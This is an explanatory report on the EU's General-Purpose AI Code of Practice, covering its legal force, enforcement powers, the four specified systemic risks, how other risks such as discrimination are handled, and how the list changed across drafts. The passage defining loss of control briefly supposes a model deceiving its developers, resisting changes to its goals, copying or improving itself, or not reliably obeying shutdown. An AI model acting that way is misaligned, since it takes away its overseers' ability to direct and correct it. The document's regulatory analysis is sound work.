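# Which risks voluntary codes of practice for general-purpose AI cover, and which they leave out

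## What a code of practice for general-purpose AI is, and how it binds

A code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of written commitments on how developers of large AI models should document and test those models and limit the harm they can do. Companies choose whether to sign. The most detailed code to date is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. It explains how a company can meet the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 places on developers of such models. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four named risks, while harms such as discrimination go through a weaker procedure. How much that difference matters depends on how far the Code binds companies, which the word "voluntary" does not describe well.

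### Models, products and the companies around them

The term "general-purpose" distinguishes the models behind chatbots from AI that does one job, such as reading X-rays. Under *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules also gives a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count,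 and one below it may be general enough.

Most people use a model only through what the Act calls an AI system. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a New Zealand government guide, describes a system as a model plus components such as hardware, software and a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The same model can be part of a coding tool, a customer-service assistant and a program that ranks job applicants.

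The distinction matters because the Act mostly regulates systems, according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts CVs, to uses with minimal or no risk. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it has no obvious place on that scale. The Act covers such models in a separate chapter, and the EU Code concerns only that chapter.

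Three kinds of company appear throughout the debate. A firm that develops a language model and sells access to it is the model's provider. A software house that builds a recruitment tool on the model is a downstream provider, and a retailer that uses the tool to screen applicants is a deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot privately at home is none of these. A company can hold more than one role. OpenAI, for example, is both the provider of its models and the downstream provider of ChatGPT.

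Only providers of models can sign the EU Code. Under the European Commission's reading of the Act, a software company that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. Deployers have no duties under the Act's rules for models, though they do have duties for some uses of AI systems. In the recruitment example, the Code therefore applies only to the model's provider, which is the company furthest from the job applicant.

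### Two layers of duty

The first layer applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company has its seat. In the European Commission's text of *Article 53* it consists of four duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the authorities;
- to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do;
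- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the two documentation duties in Article 53 unless the model is classified as having systemic risk. Article 53 mostly requires documentation. A provider must record how it tested its model, but the article does not require it to test for discrimination, for example, or to address any it finds.

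The second layer does require providers to look for risks and reduce them. It applies to models "with systemic risk", which in the Act means, roughly, a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Article 55*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its AI Act site, adds to the duties in Article 53. Providers must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may pose at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

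A training-compute threshold separates the layers. The Act presumes that a model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for counting as general-purpose. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and can argue in the same notice that its model is less capable than the Act presumes. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, they stop applying from that point.

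Training compute is a proxy for a model's abilities. It is convenient for a regulator because a company can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do, but better training methods might produce the same abilities with less compute. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. An older European Commission explainer lists some of the criteria, including test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

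### Three chapters, separately written

The EU Code follows these two layers. According to the European Commission, its chapters on Transparency and Copyright offer all providers a way to show that they comply with Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers that fall under Article 55.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the commitments in each chapter. Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form for each model, covering its design, approved uses, training data and energy consumption, among other things. The signatory keeps the form for at least ten years and answers downstream providers' requests for information within 14 days, unless there is good reason for delay. The form has a place to describe steps taken against bias in the training data, but the chapter sets no standard for the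 result.

The Copyright chapter commits signatories to collect only lawfully accessible material when they gather text and images from the web. They must respect machine-readable signals by which website owners refuse such collection, take technical steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and give rights holders a way to complain. The Code therefore covers copyright in a separate chapter rather than in its short list of risks, and that chapter applies to far more companies than the list does.

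The argument over which risks the Code covers is almost entirely about its Safety and Security chapter. A signatory to that chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risks, identifies which of those risks its model poses, and decides before release whether they are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must reduce them or hold the model back. It reports all of this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

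Thirteen independent experts wrote the text. The AI Office chose them and gave them legal advice, but did not pay them. Most came from computer science or the study of AI governance, and lawyers wrote the copyright rules. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and companies, campaign groups and academics commented on successive drafts. Model providers also had separate workshops with the drafters. This drew criticism, though the Act gives providers a stronger role in drawing up a code than it gives civil society. Unlike the committees that write European technical standards, the experts did not need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that many participants opposed.

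### What a signature changes

Signing the EU Code is optional, and providers can sign only part of it. The Commission has accepted a signature to the Safety and Security chapter alone. The duties in Articles 53 and 55, however, are mandatory. They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Signatories gain a recognised way to prove that they meet those duties. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and none existed for general-purpose models when the Code appeared.

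Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duty, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption. Commentators sometimes write that signatories to the Code enjoy the same "presumption of conformity", but neither article extends it to codes. A company that follows the Code has good evidence to offer, but the Commission can still examine the particular case and find that the evidence falls short.

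The two provisions also refer to an "approved" code, and it was not always clear what approval meant. Under the original Article 56(6), which the Future of Life Institute still displays, the AI Office and a board of member-state representatives were to assess whether a code was adequate. Separately, the Commission could "approve" a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not define the effect of general validity, but one plausible reading was that the Code would become the only accepted route to compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it.

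The Commission can no longer grant a code general validity. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, the text of which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced the paragraph that gave it this power. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy, taking "utmost account" of the board's opinion, and publishes the result. "Approved" can now hardly mean anything but "assessed as adequate", which is how the Commission already used the word. The EU Code passed that assessment on 1 August 2025. Under *Article 56*(9), the Commission may still lay down common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

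A provider that stays outside the Code has the same duties as a signatory, but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission has indicated that it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and that other providers may receive more requests for information. During the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

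Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an offence under the Act. To fine a provider, the Commission would have to conclude that it had failed in its duty under Article 53 or 55. But a signatory that ignores the Code loses its main evidence that it met that duty, and most of the relevant providers have signed. For them, the Code spells out a very general obligation to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. They have to examine the hazards that the Code names, but may pay little attention to those it leaves to their judgement, even though the Act is broader than the Code.

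### What the Commission can do to a provider

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and three articles of the Act set out the main ones. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider complies or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market.

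The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the evaluators to ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), its source code, and as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely on first examination.

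Article 93 limits the Commission's power to act on harms outside the EU Code's short list. The Commission can request measures to mitigate a risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". If a model treats some groups of users worse than others, for example, the Commission would have to show that this is a systemic risk as the Act defines it before it could use that power.

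Fines are the last resort. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum for intentional or negligent infringements at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the €15 million limit applies, so a start-up with sales of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its annual sales, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission can also fine a provider solely for refusing to hand over information or give access for an evaluation. When it sets the amount, it must take commitments under the Code into account. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

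The Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in its answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. A provider that cooperates may never receive a formal demand, but it negotiates knowing that one could come.

The Commission's AI Pact, launched to ease the introduction of the Act, was a pledge with no law behind it. It invited companies to start complying with some of the Act's main obligations voluntarily. A company that joined and did nothing might have been embarrassed, but no authority could fine it for breaking its word. But a company that left the EU Code would still have to satisfy the Commission that it meets Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, without relying on the Code.

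## Which risks the EU Code requires companies to assess

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to look for systemic risks but does not name them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter makes this duty more concrete. Every signatory to the chapter must assess a fixed list of four risks. It must also search for other systemic risks its model might pose and assess any it finds. Discrimination, loss of privacy and most other harms to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can enter a company's assessment only through this search.

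The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the chapter's obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. A few words in an appendix can determine whether those providers test for a harm thoroughly or not at all.

### The four risks on the fixed list

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter defines four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Every definition except the one for loss of control contains qualifiers that exclude most everyday misuse of AI.

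The CBRN definition covers models that enable attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The word "significantly" matters because nearly every capable model can provide some information about chemistry. Explaining how nerve agents affect the body, as many textbooks do, hardly lowers the barriers, but guiding an untrained person past the steps where amateurs usually fail would lower them a great deal. The definition also covers accidents, such as a legitimate laboratory releasing a pathogen after following a model's faulty advice.

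The core of the cyber offence definition is narrower, covering "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". Helping someone guess their partner's password is a crime in many countries, but it is neither large-scale nor sophisticated. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes programs to exploit them is clearly within the definition, which mentions both abilities. The definition gives attacks on critical infrastructure as an example, not a requirement. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a million crude scam emails. These are large-scale but not sophisticated, although the definition also mentions the scaling of attacks.

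Loss of control means people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition sets no minimum for the damage or for the number of people affected, and it doesn't require an attacker. The risk may come from the model itself, for example if it deceives its developers, resists changes to its goals, or copies or improves itself. Because of the word "reliably", the definition could also cover a model that usually, but not always, obeys an instruction to stop.

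The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people do or believe, where the targets are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This covers a campaign that sends personalised falsehoods to millions of voters, or a sustained attempt to mislead a central bank governor. It does not cover a swindler who uses a chatbot to win one pensioner's trust, even though the harm is serious. The definition gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

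The entry on manipulation also contains the fixed list's only mention of fundamental rights. According to the entry, manipulative capabilities could undermine those rights, including through exploitation based on protected characteristics (traits such as ethnicity, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination). The list does not cover discrimination in general. For example, a model that gives women worse financial advice than men treats them unequally, but it falls outside the entry because nobody is using it to distort their beliefs.

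Some of the qualifiers are stricter than others. "Large-scale", "sophisticated" and "large populations" are part of the definitions. "Significantly" appears in sentences that begin "This includes", so it describes typical cases and does not strictly exclude others. Where the meaning is unclear, signatories have agreed to read the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm. A company would therefore have a weak argument for ignoring an increase in the chance of a catastrophic attack only because the increase was modest.

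A signatory must treat all four risks as identified for every model under the chapter, even if it is confident that the model poses none of them. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola calls these "default" risks in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The company may well conclude that a risk is low, but it must analyse the risk first.

The chapter reduces some of a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to a particular risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests (apart from negligible differences), and there must be no other reason to think that the risk has grown. The earlier model may have been on the market before the Code appeared, provided there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment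 by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, objects that this lets companies avoid independent testing even though models with similar designs can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how.

### How a company searches for other risks

Under Measure 2.1, the company lists candidate risks, analyses them, and decides which are systemic.

A company starts its list from the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds about a dozen examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, threats to freedom of expression, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment and to animals, and concentration of power. The examples also include illegal or false content, which covers sexual images of children or of people who have not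 consented.

The appendix states that signatories "will draw upon" these examples, and the Code uses "will" for commitments. A company that never considered discrimination would therefore not have followed the procedure. The threshold for the list is also low, since the list covers any risk that "could stem from the model and be systemic".

In deciding which risks to assess, a company must take account of general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's panel of scientific experts. If the AI Office sent a company evidence of a new kind of harm, the company would have to consider it but could still decide that the harm was not systemic.

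The next step is to analyse the candidates, which involves their nature and their sources. Appendix 1.2 divides the nature of a risk into essential and contributing characteristics. It takes the three essential ones from the Act's definition of systemic risk:

- the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market;
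- that impact can spread at scale across the value chain, for instance from a model to the many products that companies build on it.

The six contributing characteristics make a risk more worrying: growth with the model's capabilities, growth with its reach, speed, a tendency to set off other risks, difficulty of reversal, and the potential for a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm. The appendix gives no weights for them. But the word "essential" suggests that a risk lacking one of the three basic features would not qualify, even if it had all six contributing characteristics.

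Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk. It contains 14 capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people, and 10 propensities, or tendencies in how a model behaves. The propensities include "discriminatory bias", a tendency to make things up and a lack of reliable performance. Another 13 entries concern the model's circumstances, including how many businesses use it and how closely people supervise it.

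The Code lists bias as a source of systemic risk, meaning a factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or together with others. A company that finds bias in its model therefore still has to ask what harm the bias could lead to, and whether that harm is systemic. For CBRN weapons, by contrast, the appendices list both the capability, as a source, and the resulting danger, as a specified risk, so a company that finds the capability already knows which risk it must assess.

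In the last step, the company decides which candidates are systemic risks. No outside body has to approve this decision before the model's release. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call the search an "indirect approach" that leaves it uncertain whether companies and the AI Office will consider discrimination in practice. The Code's text supports this concern about the outcome, though it requires companies to consider the question.

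### What follows from the company's answer

Once a company has identified a systemic risk, most of the chapter applies the same way whether the risk came from the fixed list or the search. The company must develop scenarios for how the harm could occur, gather outside evidence, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and continue monitoring after release. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number, if the method behind it is sound.

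The rules for the four specified risks differ from those for other risks when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four, Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger defined by what the model can do. A tier for cyber offence might begin, for example, at the point where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached, so the company has to define a more dangerous level before it has a model that reaches it.

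Tiers are also the normal method for risks that a company finds through the search, but it may use "other appropriate" criteria for those risks if tiers are unsuitable. Measure 4.1 requires the company to describe and justify these criteria but does not require them to be measurable.

The exception also removes two other duties for risks that have no tiers. For risks with tiers, the company's safety framework must describe the precautions each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

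| | Specified risk | Other risk that the company identifies | Risk that the company does not identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, testing and estimates | Required | Required | Not required |
| Standard for what is acceptable | Measurable risk tiers | Risk tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | None |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required if the company uses tiers | Not required |
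| Effect on release | No release unless the risk is acceptable | No release unless the risk is acceptable | None |
| Report to the AI Office | Results and reasons | Results and reasons | Description of the search |

Each company sets its own acceptable level of risk, even for the specified risks. ALLAI objects to this in principle, arguing that commercial firms should not decide how much danger to society is tolerable. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in requiring companies to set their criteria in advance, because they cannot then simply relax them when a release is near. However, a signatory may still revise its framework, as long as it records what it changed and why. But a later reader can at least check a measurable tier against test results, which may be impossible with a vaguer criterion.

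Whether a company identifies a risk as systemic affects its duties much more than the difference in criteria does. If a company decides that a harm is not a systemic risk, the chapter requires no scenarios, tests or safeguards for it. The company must still report serious incidents, whether or not it foresaw the risk, but these reports come after the harm has happened. ALLAI notes that a company has 15 days to report a violation of fundamental rights after learning that its model was involved.

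### An example: bias in hiring

Suppose a provider sells access to a language model that falls under the chapter. Several software firms build recruitment tools on it, and 5,000 employers across the EU use those tools to rank job applicants. The model ranks applicants whose names suggest they belong to an ethnic minority slightly below other equally qualified applicants. If two people a year lose an interview at each employer because of this, no single employer is likely to notice, but the total is 10,000 people a year.

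None of the four specified risks fits this case. No weapon or cyber attack is involved, people can still shut the model down, and nobody is trying to manipulate the recruiters. The provider could complete all its work on these four risks without testing how the model ranks applicants.

A provider whose widely used model is built into recruitment tools would have to consider discrimination when identifying systemic risks. Non-discrimination is among the examples that signatories must draw on, and a model used so widely could plausibly pose a systemic risk. The provider would have to consider these tools even if other firms make them, because the chapter's recitals extend the assessment, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, to software that may incorporate the model. Recruitment is a foreseeable use of a model that reads and compares documents. The recitals also refer to extrapolating current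 adoption rates, so having few users at launch would not be enough to rule out the risk.

The provider would next consider the nature of the risk. The harm can spread at scale, since every recruitment tool built on the model may inherit its bias. It could plausibly affect the EU market too. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring keeps employers from matching the best candidates to jobs, which is an economic loss as well as an injustice.

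The harm also has several of the contributing characteristics. It grows with the number of employers, and a single update could change rankings at all of them within days. An applicant who misses a job cannot easily recover the lost income or experience, and the resulting gap in their CV may count against them in later applications.

The provider's best argument for stopping is that the risk of discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Older and weaker models are biased too, and lawyers dispute how much more dangerous an advanced model must be for the risk to count as specific. The evidence that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while subtler bias seems to increase with size in some model families. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, partly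 because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more.

Wide use is the weaker of these two reasons. It helps show that the harm can spread and affect the market, but the Code treats reach as only a contributing characteristic, and a mediocre model can also have many users. The point about trust is more persuasive because employers may let a model rank applicants only once it can read a CV roughly as well as a recruiter, in which case the harm depends on the model's capabilities. Providers could reasonably disagree about whether to accept this argument.

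If the provider rejects bias in hiring as a risk, it does not have to test the model for it, set a limit on it or reduce it. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe how it searched for risks in the report it gives the AI Office for each model, but does not expressly require a reason for every risk it rejected. CSET explains that signatories have to publish summaries of these reports only in limited circumstances, so someone turned down for a job might never find out that the provider had considered and dismissed the problem.

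The provider must repeat the process if it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on real-world use can help them assess systemic risks. A provider that saw many recruitment firms among its customers would find it harder to repeat its earlier conclusion without investigating.

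If the provider accepts that the risk is systemic, it must continue the assessment. It has to develop scenarios, such as employers automatically rejecting everyone in the bottom half of the ranking, and test the model, perhaps by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model for research on this risk, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules and publish unwelcome results. For researchers who study discrimination, this access could be one of the most valuable results of identifying the risk as systemic.

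The provider then needs a standard for how much bias is acceptable. It could argue that tiers based on capabilities do not suit the problem, because a more biased model is not a more capable one, and it might instead set a maximum difference between the two groups' average ranks. That would be easy to measure, but the provider could also choose a looser criterion, such as an internal panel's judgement that the remaining bias is "low".

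If the model fails the provider's own standard, the provider must act before going ahead. It could retrain the model, or change the model's licence to forbid use in recruitment, and would then have to assess the risk again. If the model passes, the provider may release it even though some bias remains.

### Whether the search is optional

Critics of the Code have sometimes described the risks outside the fixed list as optional. The digital rights group CDT used that word in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) for the list where an earlier draft placed discrimination and privacy. ALLAI holds that the final version "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary".

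Neither description quite fits the final text. A signatory to the chapter must search for systemic risks, and must consider discrimination and the other examples when it does. If it identifies a systemic risk, it must analyse that risk and hold the model back while the risk is unacceptable. The Code leaves the company to judge whether a particular harm is systemic, but the company must do so in good faith and by the Act's definition. ALLAI is right that the final text brings fundamental rights into the assessment, but these rights remain secondary because a company must first decide that they are at systemic risk, and may then judge that risk by looser criteria.

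The law firm Gilbert + Tobin described the second category in the earlier draft as "only if you find it". That phrase also fits the final version, though companies must look. A signatory that never considered discrimination would have broken its commitment under Measure 2.1, and the AI Office could establish this from the company's records. If the company had considered discrimination and decided it was not a systemic risk, the AI Office would have to show that this judgement was wrong.

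## How the list changed between the first draft and the final text

The experts who wrote the EU Code published three drafts before the final text. Large-scale discrimination was on the compulsory list in the first two drafts but was dropped in the third. The best-known criticism of the Code appeared in the weeks after the third draft, and part of it no longer applies to the version that companies signed.

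The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024, after a public consultation and a workshop with model providers (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gives the dates of the second and third drafts. The final version was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July.

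| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Status of other risks | Risk tiers for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify further systemic risks" | Severity tiers for the sources of any identified risk |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories "commit to considering" them, but elsewhere are only "invited to draw from" them | Required for any identified risk |
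| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Listed "for potential consideration" | Optional |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Signatories "will draw upon" them in their search | Required unless unsuitable |

### Six compulsory risks, then five

The six entries in the first draft were short and broad. The one on discrimination read "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The entry on cyber offence covered abilities such as finding or exploiting software flaws, and did not require an attack to be large or sophisticated. The entry on manipulation also covered loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge.

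The first draft required very little on risks outside its main list. Signatories "may identify" further risks, such as major accidents and large-scale privacy infringements, so a company could have kept its commitments without ever considering privacy. The drafters presented this as provisional. They asked participants which risks to add to the main list and how to deal with AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. They received 354 submissions on the draft.

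Five weeks later, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) kept discrimination on the compulsory list and described it in more detail. Its examples included high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from a model to many products built on it. The biased recruitment tools in the previous section fit this description almost exactly. Under this draft, the model's provider would have had to assess the problem without first debating whether it was systemic. But the entry excluded intentional misuse, so it would not have covered an employer who deliberately used a model to screen out a minority.

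The other entries became narrower. Cyber offence now covered "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, and the example for CBRN weapons was "significantly lowering" the barriers for attackers. Most of the qualifiers that keep everyday misuse off the final list therefore date from December 2024, when the draft list still included discrimination.

The same draft moved automated AI research from its own entry into "loss of human oversight". The third draft restored the name "loss of control" because participants had found it clearer. The final text includes a model autonomously creating or improving AI as one way people might lose control. The first draft had treated faster AI development as a risk in its own right, so its entry would have covered a model that doubled the speed of a company's research while the staff remained fully in charge. That case is hard to fit into the final definition.

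The second draft was inconsistent about whether signatories had to consider risks outside the five. One section committed them to considering privacy infringements, sexual images of children, non-consensual intimate images and several other harms. In the section on identifying risks, they were only "invited to draw from" the same list.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did, however, set strict requirements for any risk that a provider identified. The provider had to define risk tiers, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable, and estimate when it would reach each tier it had not yet reached. A provider would have had to do this for discrimination too. The drafters also published their criteria for choosing risks. They warned that the list might eventually belong in guidelines from the AI Office, since the Act's definition of systemic risk applies to every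 provider, not only signatories.

### Discrimination leaves the compulsory list

After the drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) cut the compulsory list to four risks in March 2025. It moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the list "for potential consideration", alongside privacy, sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. No earlier draft had made the other three compulsory.

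The drafters explained in their notes on the changes that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought that other laws, or other parts of the Act, dealt better with some of the risks they had removed, but stressed that they considered those risks serious.

The notes attribute a different change to participants' feedback. Risk tiers became optional for risks outside the four after some participants said that tiers might not be appropriate there. Tiers are hard to apply to discrimination, for example, because a company can hardly forecast when its models will become more biased. But the drafters could have dropped the tiers for discrimination and still kept it on the compulsory list, so this feedback does not explain its removal.

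The published notes do not name anyone who asked for discrimination to be taken off the list. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) described the process as "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Two of them had taken part in the drafting, and Caroli had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer. They reported that a participant at a workshop for civil society had talked about reducing the demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The remark fits their explanation, but a comment from one unnamed participant is weak evidence for why the drafters removed a particular risk.

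Companies wanted a lighter text. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomed some improvements but objected to provisions it considered too complex or "beyond AI Act requirements". It argued that these would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit.

But businesses disagreed about what the list should include. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected to the selected risks in its comments on the first draft and again in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third. It wanted regular updates to the Code so that companies could focus on "more immediate concerns" instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

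### Whether the third draft made other risks optional

Like CDT, Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues called the second category of risks in the third draft "optional", and they objected that it had previously been "additional". As evidence, they quoted the drafters' note on risk tiers, but "optional" in that note describes the tiers, not the risks.

The rule on the risks themselves was stricter. A company had to select for assessment any other systemic risks it could reasonably foresee its model posing, "provided that they are specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. It also had to record in its report to the AI Office how it had selected risks.

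Even so, the critics had good reasons to worry. The heading "for potential consideration" sounds optional, and the drafters wrote of "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Companies had to take the longer list into account only "as appropriate". The drafters had also just removed discrimination while focusing the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider could easily have concluded that discrimination failed the test for additional risks as well.

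Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues illustrated the problem with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the AI Office classified R1 as posing systemic risk and DeepSeek signed the Code, they argued, the company "would not even have to address" risks such as harmful bias. This overstates the gap in the draft, because DeepSeek would have had to assess bias if it was a foreseeable systemic risk specific to the model's advanced capabilities. In practice, though, the company could have decided after a brief internal discussion that it didn't need to address bias.

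The critics also objected on legal grounds, as did the Act's lead negotiators in a letter to the Commission that month. Both argued that a model's wide adoption could make a risk systemic, even if the risk did not come from the model's most advanced capabilities.

### What the final version restored

The third draft listed the four selected risks first and put the others in a second appendix. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), instead lists the broad types of risk first, including risks to fundamental rights, and presents the four specified risks as derived from them. The new order has little legal effect by itself, but the rules for searching for risks changed too.

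Under the third draft, a company had to select an additional risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose one. The final text requires every signatory to search for other risks without that condition, and to consider a list of examples. The examples include public mental health and concentration of power, which were not on the third draft's list.

The final text is firmer on privacy than any of the drafts. A signatory that never considered privacy could have defended itself under the first draft, and probably under the second and third.

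However, a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the requirement that worried critics most. It has moved from the measure itself to an appendix, but providers can still use it to argue that discrimination doesn't qualify, as they could in March.

The drafters did not change their minds about this test. In a statement issued with the final chapter and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A company that wanted to leave out discrimination could cite that statement, though it is not part of the Code.

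The final text only partly restored risk tiers for other risks, because it makes an exception where tiers are unsuitable. The third draft let companies define tiers by a model's tendencies or by harmful outcomes, such as the number of people wrongly rejected for a job, but the final text defines them mainly by capabilities. This makes it easier to argue that tiers are unsuitable for discrimination risks.

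The definitions of the four risks also changed, but not all in the same direction. The third draft's definition of loss of control referred to "large-scale safety or security threats", a minimum scale that the final definition omits. The entry on manipulation no longer lists large-scale fraud as an example, though a fraud that deceives a large population may still qualify.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that had criticised the third draft, called the final version "more balanced" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) and welcomed its broader approach to systemic risk. It remained concerned that the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger protection of fundamental rights. Both judgements fit the final text, which restored and strengthened the duty to consider the wider list but did not return discrimination to the place it had held until March.

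### The complaint about late changes

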